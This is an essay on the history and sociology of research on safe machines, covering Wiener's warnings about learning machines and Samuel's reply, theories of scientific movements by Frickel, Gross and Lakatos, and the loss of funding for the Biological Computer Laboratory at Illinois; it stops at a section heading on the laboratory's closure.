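# Why earlier research programmes on safe machines lapsed, and what sustains AI safety research now

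## How research programmes gain and lose support

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics took formal shape from the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. Work on similar worries began much earlier. In the 1950s and 1960s, people in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned about the purposes that automatic machines might end up serving. From 1982 to about 2000, researchers developed ways to check and certify expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules and facts supplied by human experts. From the early 2000s, another group, working in what is called machine ethics, tried to build artificial moral agents, which are machines that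 take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do.

It may be wrong to treat these as three failures and expect AI safety to be the fourth, because the cybernetic warnings perhaps never amounted to a research programme, and parts of the other two may have survived inside other fields. Still, whether AI safety will keep its support matters to people deciding whether to work on it or fund it. A doctoral student who enters the field commits several years in the hope that there will be jobs afterwards. A foundation that funds the work will want to know whether it would continue without the foundation's money and, if not, whether it would leave anything others could use. Sociologists and philosophers of science have studied how research gains and loses support, mostly in quite different fields, and their answers disagree in useful ways.

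### Lapse, absorption and revival

A research programme is work by several people, over years, on a shared set of problems with shared methods. It depends on institutional support: money, posts, degree courses, journals, meetings and sometimes official requirements. A programme lapses when its funding, meetings and recruitment end while its problem remains unsolved. If it stops because it has done its job, that is not a failure.

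The evidence that a research programme has lapsed is mostly administrative. Funders decline to renew grants, universities leave a post empty when its holder retires, a workshop series ends, a journal closes, and nobody replaces the last doctoral students when they graduate. None of these is enough on its own to show a lapse. When the Biological Computer Laboratory, a centre of cybernetic research, closed, its people and problems could have moved elsewhere. Citations are weak evidence either way, because they can continue long after the last active researcher has left and can stop while a method is still in daily use.

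The second possibility is absorption, in which a programme's ideas or methods survive inside another field, often under another name. Signs of it include former members who hold posts in the new field, and textbooks, technical standards or software that contain the old methods. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) explains that citation counts miss this because scholars can come to take an idea so much for granted that they stop citing its source, which sociologists call "obliteration by incorporation". Cheng, Smith and colleagues therefore traced words and phrases instead. They identified nearly 60,000 new ideas that entered the scientific literature between 1993 and 2016 and followed them through 38 million publications. Even this method would probably lose an idea whose new users had renamed it, so somebody eventually has to read the old and new work together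 to check whether the method is the same.

A lapsed programme is revived when money, posts and students return to its problem and the new work has a traceable link to the old, such as a person, a citation or a reused technique. Without such a link, later researchers have rediscovered the problem. Rediscovery is decent evidence that the problem is real and persistent, but weak evidence of how well the people who first worked on it could sustain their work. The three outcomes can overlap. A programme's meetings may end while another discipline keeps using its best method, and a later generation may take up the original question again.

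### Frickel and Gross on movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), applies ideas from the study of social movements to science, to identify the social conditions under which a new line of research is most likely to emerge, gain prestige and reach some institutional stability. It defines a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised effort to pursue a programme of research or thought that other people in the field resist. The core members of such a movement knowingly pursue a more or less coherent programme. Their practices go against what the field expects, and the movement is political because it would redistribute attention, posts and money. Every such movement is temporary, so an account of one needs to explain when it ended and what it left behind, rather than the mere fact that it ended.

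Under the requirement of resistance, a group of engineers who improve a testing method to general approval is not a movement, however good the method, and the theory may have little to offer on why their funding stopped. It therefore matters, for each historical case, whether anybody opposed it. Present AI safety fits at least the organisational part of the definition well. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, in which Ahmed and colleagues described close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

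Frickel and Gross offer four propositions.

An intellectual movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. The blog essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* explains that a grievance makes potential members ready to act. The sudden arrival of newcomers can have a similar effect, as when women and African-American scholars entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not match their experience.

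The second proposition is that movements do better when conditions give them access to research funding, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige. The third concerns recruitment sites, where members have sustained contact with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. An advocate who gains influence at such a site can bring in others.

The fourth is about framing, meaning how members describe their ideas to the people whose support they need. Success depends on connecting those ideas to what people in the field already care about. Much of this depends on intellectual identity, because academics join movements that fit their picture of the kind of thinker they are. *R5* (2023), an anonymous set of reading notes on the article, lists three more parts of framing: claims about what the group stands for, a story about its origins, and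 its position relative to competitors.

The first proposition is about emergence and the other three are about success, which is closer to the question of why a programme lapses but not the same. The complaint proposition could be extended to survival if a programme weakens when its eminent backers retire, lose interest or get what they wanted. That is plausible, but Frickel and Gross did not propose it.

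All four propositions are also statements of likelihood, which the authors based on a comparison of case studies. They paid particular attention to failed movements, because failures help in judging what would have happened under other conditions. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the phrase "general theory" and suggests speaking of generalisations about what helps or impedes a movement, since the authors' article has little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced particular outcomes. Muehlhauser (2014) called the propositions promising but "merely a starting point" in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Asked what practical use the theory might have, Frickel answered that it was still under development.

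### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

In the same interview, Frickel called the belief that the best new ideas drive science comforting but largely mistaken. He argued that a good idea is necessary but not enough, and that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. The philosopher Imre Lakatos instead attributed success almost entirely to the merit of the ideas.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, used the term "research programme" more narrowly than the definition above. He meant a series of theories with a shared "hard core" of claims that supporters have decided not to give up. When a prediction fails, supporters keep the core and adjust a belt of auxiliary assumptions around it. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, for example, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravity and looks for an unseen planet pulling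 on it. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and, from time to time, some of the new predictions turn out true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only protect the core. Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's favourite contrast was Marxism, whose defenders, in his view, explained each failed prediction after the event.

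Lakatos offered a standard for judging whether it is reasonable to continue with a programme, not a forecast of who will get a grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes his remark that no theory of rationality will explain why Mendelian genetics disappeared in Soviet Russia in the 1950s. It disappeared because Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, dominated Soviet biology and persecuted the geneticists. Applying Lakatos's standard to institutional support requires the further assumption that researchers and funders notice when a programme stops producing results and then leave it. He supplied part of this assumption in a footnote, which says that setbacks lead most individual scientists to shelve a programme and join others that offer "cheaper successes".

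His example suggests that being right may not be enough to sustain a research programme. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods, which advanced chemistry but did not prove him right. In 1860 Jean Stas, tired of the effort, declared the idea without foundation. Others still supported it, and in the 1880s William Crookes suggested that some measured weights might be averages. He was close, but the specific theories he built on that suggestion were false.

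The hidden mistake was assuming that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that some substances behave identically in every chemical reaction but differ physically. The chlorine that chemists knew was a mixture of such substances. According to Lakatos, there had never been a good reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but many of the people working on it had left, and it was vindicated by a side result of work in a distant field. By the definitions above, this looks more like rediscovery than revival.

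Clegg, Cunha and Berti combine the two views in *Research Movements and Theorizing Dynamics in Management and Organization Studies*. They treat the research programme as the sequence of theories, and the movement as the researchers, centres, journals and tools that maintain it. They argue that programmes lose momentum when the movement neglects its organising tasks: deciding how open the community should be, maintaining its craft, balancing new work against continuity, and having some effect outside the community. A movement that only exploits its core ideas will degenerate in Lakatos's sense, so poor results can stem from poor organisation. Their cases come from management research, and it's unclear how well the argument applies to other fields.

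In Cheng and colleagues' data, new ideas spread further when they reached large networks of otherwise unconnected authors, and when researchers used them consistently, linked them to prominent concepts and fitted them into existing traditions. These conditions mattered more later on than when an idea was first introduced. However, the study measures the spread of terms, which can happen without funding for the research itself.

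### Seven conditions for keeping support

Frickel and Gross's propositions give four conditions. Lakatos suggests another, and two more come from the peculiar position of research whose purpose is to make somebody else's technology safe. Together they are:

1. Complaints by high-status people, who object to how the field works and go on objecting.
2. Access to resources: money, posts, equipment, data, prestige.
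3. Recruitment sites, where members regularly meet people who might join.
4. Framing that fits the concerns of the field whose support the programme needs.
5. Results that accumulate, so that later work can do things that earlier work could not, and outsiders can see it.
6. Outside demand: a customer, regulator, insurer or law that requires the work.
7. Survival of the host field, the larger field or technology on whose money, people and relevance the programme depends.

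The last three conditions are hypotheses. The condition about results loosely adapts Lakatos's test, which requires a research programme to predict new facts. That requirement suits physics, but not a method for finding contradictions in a set of rules, let alone an argument about what a machine ought to do. The looser condition is therefore that researchers build on each other's work rather than keep starting again.

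Outside demand differs from framing because it can work without persuasion. A company that must certify a system before selling it will pay for checks even if its engineers find them uninteresting. But such work may stop as soon as the requirement ends.

Safety research usually studies something that people in another field, its host field, build. If they stop building it, the research loses both its subject and its funding. *Toward a General Theory*, Fligstein and McAdam's account of social fields, gives some support for considering the host field, because the theory's basic elements include a field's wider environment and shocks from outside it. But a thriving host field can also harm safety research by hiring away its researchers or offering them the easier successes that Lakatos had in mind.

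Each of these claims could turn out false. A programme that lapsed while a legal requirement was still in force would be evidence that outside demand is not enough protection. One that outlived its host technology would show that the host is not indispensable, and one that kept its posts for decades without building on its own results would be evidence against the fifth condition. The conditions also cause one another. A law brings money, which pays for posts, and a department with posts becomes a place to recruit researchers. When several conditions fail within a few years, the order in which they failed is the best clue to the cause, so dated records of grants and meetings are more useful than memoirs.

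### What case histories can and cannot establish

Frickel told Muehlhauser that his own method, the case study, is not designed to produce general knowledge, because it aims for rich detail about a single instance. He wanted studies comparing disciplines and countries, and research on how movements emerge and decline over long periods. Researchers who study political protest have found that protests come in waves, with one movement creating openings for the next. Frickel saw hints of the same pattern in scholarship, where new interdisciplinary social sciences clustered in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, but he had not yet found a systematic way to identify and code movements across fields. If the pattern is real, the period in which a programme was active may contribute as much to its decline as anything its members did.

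A dozen cases are also too few to assign weights to the seven conditions. Each condition either holds or fails, so they can combine in 128 ways, and the cases leave almost all of those combinations empty. The cases can still reveal exceptions and show that a condition was absent when a programme lapsed, and sometimes how its absence did the harm.

Studying only failed movements can suggest causes of failure but cannot test them, because successful movements may have had the same weaknesses. *Why do social movements fail* (2019) looks for lessons for effective altruism and the rationality community in the Spanish Enlightenment and the General Semantics movement, both of which its author judges to have failed in their time. If most young fields are short of money, a shortage of money does not distinguish the ones that died. Testing such explanations also requires looking at fields that grew,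 such as genetic toxicology, whose rise Frickel has written a book about.

Hindsight also distorts the record. Lakatos pointed out that scientists often recognise an experiment as decisive only decades later. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment settled the dispute between the wave and particle theories of light, but other scientists accepted this only after Fresnel had developed the wave programme much further. Judgements about whether a programme has ended also change over time. An observer could reasonably have called Prout's idea dead in 1870 and vindicated in 1920. Any judgement that a programme has lapsed therefore needs a date, as does any claim that its members should have foreseen the end.

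A research programme can change its name and carry on, or keep its name while its content changes. The meaning of "AI safety" is still unsettled. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition, on which any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems belongs to the field. It argues that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, yet they often treat work that meets it as marginal or as belonging elsewhere. The label has also broadened. *Studying People to Study AI* describes a field that began with a technical focus on making systems act as people intend and has since taken in technical governance and system safety. A historian who counted papers with "AI safety" in the title could mistake the adoption of a new label for growth, and could miss research on the same harms that never used the phrase.

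## Norbert Wiener's warnings about automatic machines

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, which he named and made widely known with a book in 1948. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, he began to write and lecture about the social and ethical effects of cybernetics soon after the Second World War. His best-known warning about machines began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed in May 1960. He returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion.

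### From learning machines to the monkey's paw

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by disputing the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so its makers can always step in and change what it does. He thought this was false of machines that learn. His main evidence was a checkers program, written by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, that improved with practice.

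A simple game-playing program of the time scored each legal move on measures such as pieces gained, freedom of movement and command of the board. It gave each measure a weight and played the move with the highest total. If the weights never changed, an opponent who found a trick that worked could keep using it. A learning program also kept a record of past games. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which weights would have favoured the positions that occurred mostly in won games, and then played on with those. The weights for command, mobility and number of pieces might change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

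Wiener thought people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but that this might take until years or generations after the machine has finished its task. The delay is a problem because people steer by feedback, as when a driver sees the car drifting and corrects it. Wiener compared the supervisor of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because no information reaches him about where his limbs are. The supervisor may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, the unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

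Wiener expected learning machines to carry out instructions literally, even when the result was not what people meant. He compared them to the magic in "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple use a talisman to wish for £200, and then their son's employer offers them that sum in sympathy because the factory's machinery has killed him. Similarly, if generals tell a machine to win a war game under the usual scoring, it may win on points at the cost of the whole nation, unless the definition of victory includes national survival. Wiener concluded that people who use machines they cannot interrupt must be sure that they have put in "the purpose which we really desire".

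People misstate what they want all the time, and it usually does little harm because they watch the results and change their minds. In the book, Wiener argued that misstating a goal becomes more dangerous when nobody can inspect the process until it has reached that goal. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. He also thought fail-safe devices were insufficient, because an engineer must recognise that a pump might explode before designing it to fail by emptying itself instead.

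Wiener also proposed that a human expert should teach a translation machine by exercises and keep the final say over what it produced. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in automated diagnosis. More generally, he called for an independent study of systems that combine people and machines, which he believed was already under way.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what was put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. The reply reached the newspapers. According to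 Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, they had been presenting Wiener as a better-educated version of Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would come to rule people.

Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear of a machine with a will of its own. Wiener had partly invited it by taking Butler's prediction seriously and comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up managing their masters. But the monkey's paw has no will either. It harms the couple by carrying out their instruction and adding nothing of its own, which is more or less how Samuel described a computer. If every intention in the machine comes from the programmer, so does any mistake in how the programmer stated the goal, and "subsidiary intentions" may then serve the mistaken goal very efficiently. Obedience doesn't solve the problem of speed either, since an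 obedient machine can still finish before anybody has understood what it is doing.

Samuel's own research counted against a strong reading of his reply, on which a machine cannot surprise its maker. In the abstract of his 1959 paper on the checkers program, Samuel reported that a computer can learn to play better than the person who wrote the program, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without knowing what weights they should have. His rules determined how the weights changed, so in one sense he had put in everything that came out, but he could not have supplied the final weights himself. Wiener made the same distinction in 1964, arguing that if the designer had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. Wiener also conceded that Samuel was no checkers expert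 and, with some instruction and practice, could win again.

Samuel held his view for the rest of his career. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's view in 1952, when Wiener expected little harm from computers because they were so inferior to the brain.

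### Military research after 1945

During the war Wiener had been eager to work for the military. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, describes how he offered his services to the National Defense Research Committee, which linked American scientists with the armed forces, and proposed several projects. The committee took up one of them, a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached its height. The shell could take 20 seconds to get there. The organisation that soon took over the committee had practically unlimited money. The device's predictions were also easy to test, because they could be compared with the aircraft's actual position.

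After the war Wiener refused to do such work. A researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime report that could help in designing guided missiles, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter of refusal. He later explained that he had decided to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the new techniques (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). He seems to have regarded speaking out as a duty.

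It is hard to say how much this harmed him. The armed forces paid for much of American computing research in those years, so he was turning away from the largest funder in the field. But he kept his chair at MIT, lectured at Yale, published in *Science* and belonged to a group developing artificial limbs. He did not use the 1960 article or the 1964 book to ask for money to study the dangers he described. The clearer loss was access to information, because the armed forces ran the war games that were his best example of a machine pursuing the wrong purpose. When Wiener wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union might be considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, he could add only that he knew nothing to contradict it.

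The publicity did not bring him organised support either. He hoped to find it in the labour movement, whose members had an obvious stake in automation. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces a passage in which he says he found union officials expert in wages and shop-floor disputes but unprepared for larger questions about whether there would be work at all. He also wrote for general readers, people interested in religion and a Soviet philosophy journal, but these audiences were not going to build or test learning machines, even if they agreed with him.

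### Good, Vinge and other warnings before 2000

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good made a different argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote his conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that covers most of what had worried Wiener.

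Burden and colleagues follow the idea through a few later writers. Lukasiewicz, in *The Ignorance Explosion*, feared that such machines would make humans redundant. Vernor Vinge (1993) drew heavily on Good in an essay that popularised the "singularity", a term John von Neumann had used in the 1950s for the point where technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction. In 1994 two AI researchers, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, separately asked the more practical question of how a planning program could avoid causing harm.

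The speculative work influenced people, but Burden and colleagues, in their account of these decades, name no grant, student or experiment that came from Good's paper, Lukasiewicz's or Vinge's. They describe the work as speculation without a formal framework or supporting observations, and they think the scepticism it met was reasonable. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about global catastrophes, placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. The first organisation in Burden and colleagues' history is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, initially to build a safe advanced AI.

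### Was there a programme of "cybernetic safety"?

"Cybernetic safety" was never a research programme, so it could not lapse. Wiener had identified a problem and drawn a prominent critic and a great deal of press attention, but he had no team working on it and no agreed way to make progress. The Macy conferences, where cyberneticians had met, focused on other topics and ended in 1953. Vinge did build on Good, but one essay drawing on another after 28 years shows little continuity.

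Wiener's argument may not have been part of that thread. Burden and colleagues' section on early ideas goes from Turing to Good to Vinge without mentioning him. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, notes the "strong overlap" between his article and the forum's themes. People who had learned the ideas from Wiener would probably not find the overlap striking, which suggests that the forum rediscovered them. Later writers do cite him, but as a predecessor who had reached the same conclusion, not as someone whose work they were continuing.

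Part of the reason nobody turned the warnings into research may be that the machines were too weak for anybody to feel threatened. Samuel's program won a publicised game against Robert Nealey in 1962, but the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says that people came to exaggerate the achievement and that the program never lived up to its billing. Burck's 1964 *Fortune* article, *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, described how researchers struggled to program pattern recognition because people often cannot say how they do it themselves. But weakness cannot be the whole explanation. By 1981 Samuel was writing about a million-fold reduction in the size of components, and he suspected that the new chips would have made Wiener more fearful. He still thought the fears mistaken, and nearly twenty more years passed before Yudkowsky's institute opened.

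The lack of a testable problem is a more serious explanation. The rules of checkers settle who has won, so the purpose put into a checkers program is the one its maker wants. The one well-known learning machine played checkers, and was therefore badly suited to showing what happens when the two purposes differ.

Wiener noticed that checkers programs were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because they used the same scoring throughout the game. That scoring suited a crowded board but worked less well once few pieces remained and the task was to manoeuvre into position. This is a harmless case of a measure that stops matching the aim. Wiener treated it as a technical weakness and suggested that the program learn a separate policy for the endgame. He did not propose varying the scoring deliberately and recording when the play went wrong, though a researcher could have done so.

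Wiener was at MIT, one of the main centres of AI research, and had friends who worked on chess programs. The remaining explanation, that he was a critic outside the main laboratories, is therefore wrong if taken literally. But he was an outsider in the narrower sense that he wrote about other people's learning machines, while Samuel had one to experiment on. Wiener's standing got his warnings published in *Science*, but a graduate student persuaded by the article would have found no project to join.

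## Cybernetics and the closing of the Biological Computer Laboratory

Nobody set up a laboratory to study the dangers Wiener described, but cybernetics had conferences, a society and, from 1958, a well-funded laboratory at the University of Illinois. A safety programme that grew out of Wiener's warnings would have been part of cybernetics, and by the mid-1970s the field could hardly have supported one. The Illinois laboratory left dated records of its grants, failed applications and director's letters, so the usual explanations for the decline can be checked against the order of events.

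### Feedback and the Macy conferences

In feedback control, a system measures the result of its last action and uses that measurement to set its next action. Suppose a room is at 12°C and the people in it want 20°C. Every ten minutes, a controller measures the gap and changes the temperature by half of it. The first gap is 8 degrees, so the room warms by 4 degrees to 16, then by 2 to 18, then by 1 to 19. If somebody opens a window and the room cools to 15, the same rule warms it toward 20 again.

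A stronger correction can make the error grow at every step. If the controller changes the temperature by two and a half times the gap, for example, the readings are 12, 32, 2 and 47. In general, correcting by *k* times the gap leaves a new gap of (1 − *k*) times the old one, so the temperature settles at the target only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

The controller seems to have a purpose, although it only subtracts and multiplies. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow proposed explaining purposeful behaviour in animals and machines in roughly this way. From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for a series of conferences in New York on such "circular causal" mechanisms. The meetings took the name "cybernetics" from Wiener's book at the suggestion of Heinz von Foerster, a physicist newly arrived from Vienna (Umpleby, 2008, *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United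 States*). Warren McCulloch, who studied the nervous system, chaired them. The members included mathematicians, engineers, psychiatrists, zoologists and anthropologists.

Participants in the cybernetics meetings disagreed about what the field's machines and methods could show. In 1952 the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented the homeostat, a machine that changed its own settings until it returned to equilibrium. Müller, in *A Brief History of the BCL*, quotes Bigelow's objection that it might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". According to Malapi-Nelson, some natural scientists thought the common language was too vague to be worth the effort, and the biologist Max Delbrück refused to come back. Many of the social scientists were attracted by the prospect of applying the methods to societies, but Wiener himself doubted that this would work.

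By 1951 both Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann had stopped attending. That year Wiener also ended his friendship with McCulloch, sending a colleague a telegram that cut all connection with the group's projects. Malapi-Nelson, drawing on a 2005 biography of Wiener, says the break happened because Wiener's wife accused McCulloch's young colleagues of seducing the couple's daughter. She seems to have invented the accusation, and the men learned of it only ten years later. One of them, Walter Pitts, burned his unpublished doctoral research on three-dimensional neural networks and never recovered.

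### A new name and a new society

In the summer of 1956, researchers met at Dartmouth College to discuss "artificial intelligence", a name the mathematician John McCarthy had chosen for the proposal. In a 1988 book review, McCarthy explained that he had chosen it partly to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought the field's concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to write programs that manipulated symbols on digital computers, whereas many cyberneticians built circuits whose currents and voltages behaved like the systems they were studying.

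In *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, Asaro argues that cybernetics and AI were not clearly separate until the end of the 1960s. He points out that McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, all founders of AI, attended the first conference on self-organising systems in 1959, alongside McCulloch and von Foerster. Umpleby therefore dates the separation too early when he says that people interested in the brain and people interested in useful programs parted at Dartmouth and had little to do with each other afterwards.

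The American Society for Cybernetics was founded in 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, and had more to do with the Cold War than with the conferences. The Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously because some officials hoped it would help them run a planned economy. After the "missile gap" of the 1960 election campaign, people in Washington began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". The society's founders came from a lunch club whose members worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, IBM and Univac, among others. A National Science Foundation grant helped the society start a journal.

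That was a kind of outside demand, but it depended on fear of a rival and didn't require anyone to do any particular work. The society later lost control of its journal in a dispute with the publisher, and held no meetings in the late 1970s. After it reorganised, it usually had fewer than 400 members, and in Umpleby's account membership fell to about a hundred after it decided in 1987 to focus on one branch of the subject.

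### The laboratory at Illinois

Von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on 1 January 1958, inside the university's Department of Electrical Engineering. He had been running a laboratory for electron tubes, which transistors were making obsolete, and had spent a sabbatical studying with McCulloch and Rosenblueth. The new laboratory attracted Ashby, who was a professor there from 1961, and later the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana.

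In its early years the laboratory mostly built machines. Murray Babcock, a doctoral student, made a network of artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger with use. Another machine, the Numarete, counted the objects on a grid of light sensors. All its cells worked at once, so it did not have to count the objects one by one, and it gave the answer in a fifth of a second. The laboratory also built the Air Force an electronic model of how the inner ear separates sounds.

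Müller lists 25 grants with their sponsors and dates. The Air Force gave 15, including 11 through its Office of Scientific Research. The Army and the Navy gave one each. Civilian government agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, gave six, and private foundations gave two. The list has no amounts, so the laboratory's total income is unknown. The university covered only a small part of the costs, and even the secretary's wages had to come from research money.

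This arrangement left von Foerster free to hire a philosopher, publish on music and pursue whatever ideas he chose. It also meant the laboratory taught almost no courses in its first ten years and had no curriculum of its own. Students joined by working on a funded project. According to Maturana, who could not remember anything one would call a laboratory meeting, only von Foerster understood everybody's work.

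The laboratory could survive the loss of one sponsor while it had others. The Navy paid for its founding project and then withdrew. Asaro dates the withdrawal to the end of 1963, while Müller lists the contract as ending in July 1961. Whichever date is right, the laboratory continued for at least another decade, mostly on Air Force money.

### The loss of military money

In April 1968 the laboratory had seven grants running. Six of them had expired by the end of September 1969, and on 1 October the Air Force replaced two, which left the laboratory with three at the start of 1970. A year later it had one, and after September 1972 it had none until a small foundation grant began in September 1973. These counts are based on the dates in Müller's list and don't reflect the size of each grant, but they suggest that the decline began before 1970, the year he gives for its start.

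The laboratory's patrons at the Air Force research office were Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, both civilians in its Directorate of Information Sciences. Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, describes their sudden removal through the experience of Ernst von Glasersfeld, a University of Georgia researcher funded by the same office. Glasersfeld's contract ended in December 1969, and the office had promised to renew it with more money and at least one extra post. On 6 January he received a telegram saying that there was no money, and he had to tell his three employees. Swanson had been planning a new centre for cognitive science at Georgia, in which the Illinois group was to take part.

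In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Gotthard Günther, the philosopher on his staff, that he was in Washington almost every second week, looking for somebody to take over their projects. He said new opportunities appeared briefly before officials closed them off too. He was also trying to help as many students as possible finish their doctorates and find jobs, so that he would not have to support them the following year. In August Günther learned that the Air Force would not fund his next proposal.

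The other common explanation for the loss is the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. Müller describes it as limiting military support to projects that produced results with direct military applications, and Umpleby as cutting off research unrelated to a military mission. Congress passed it in November 1969 as section 203 of the act authorising military procurement for fiscal year 1970. It barred the use of that money for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This was a little looser than Müller's version, because a project did not need to have produced anything yet. The following year Congress weakened the test, requiring only that the Secretary of Defense see a potential relationship to a military function.

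So the strict rule applied to a single year's authorisation, and only to defence money. It did not stop the Air Force from giving the laboratory a new two-year grant in October 1970. Most of the grants running in 1968 ended before the amendment became law, although officials could have seen it coming during 1969. The amendment may well have made them more cautious for longer than its text required. It may also have contributed to the removal of Wooster and Swanson, since the two events were only weeks apart, but Glasersfeld thought the main reason was their civilian status. If the law alone had been the obstacle, relaxing it should have helped. The loss of two officials who knew and liked the work better explains why the money did not return.

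### Applications to civilian funders

Von Foerster and his colleagues kept applying. The proposals in Müller's appendix give the sums they asked for, though not what anyone paid:

| Date | Funder | Sum requested | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | Office of Education | $139,000 for one year | The existing grant ended in August 1970 |
| August 1970 | Air Force | $69,875 for the first year | A grant ran from October 1970 |
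| June 1971 | Air Force | $50,000 for the first year | Funding ended in September 1972 |
| February 1972 | National Science Foundation | $917,841 for four years | No grant |
| June 1972 | Air Force | $99,906 | No grant |
| June 1973 | POINT Foundation | $16,000 | A grant for one year |

The laboratory sent its large application of 1972 to a programme called Research Applied to National Needs. It proposed a public information system that people would use in ordinary language, from terminals in everyday places. The system would answer a question or reply with another question that led towards an answer, and it would also store the questions. This was a serious attempt to reframe the laboratory's work for a funder interested in social problems. But the laboratory requested about $230,000 a year, more than three times the annual sum in its Air Force application of 1970, and nobody knew how to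 build the system.

Müller quotes anonymous reviewers from several fields. A specialist in perception thought the proposed machines could not cope with even the known range of human perception. A computer expert recommended a different programming language, and a social scientist doubted that research on cognition would do society much good. A reviewer who knew the work of Terry Winograd and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers at MIT, found the proposal so incredible that he hardly knew how to describe his reaction. Müller reads the reviews as evidence of how badly single disciplines treat work that crosses their borders. He may be right, but the reviewers could also have been right to doubt that the project was feasible. In a later interview, Müller told von Foerster that the problem was still unsolved and asked what his chances of solving it had been. Von Foerster said they had been extremely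 good.

By August 1972 von Foerster was paying the laboratory's one remaining assistant and all its other expenses himself. In May 1973 he learned that the last government office that had not yet refused him did not intend to help. He told his wife that he did not want to spend his old age teaching introductory electrical engineering. In the summer of 1974 he told the head of department of his decision, and the head, by von Foerster's account, sighed audibly with relief.

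### When the laboratory closed

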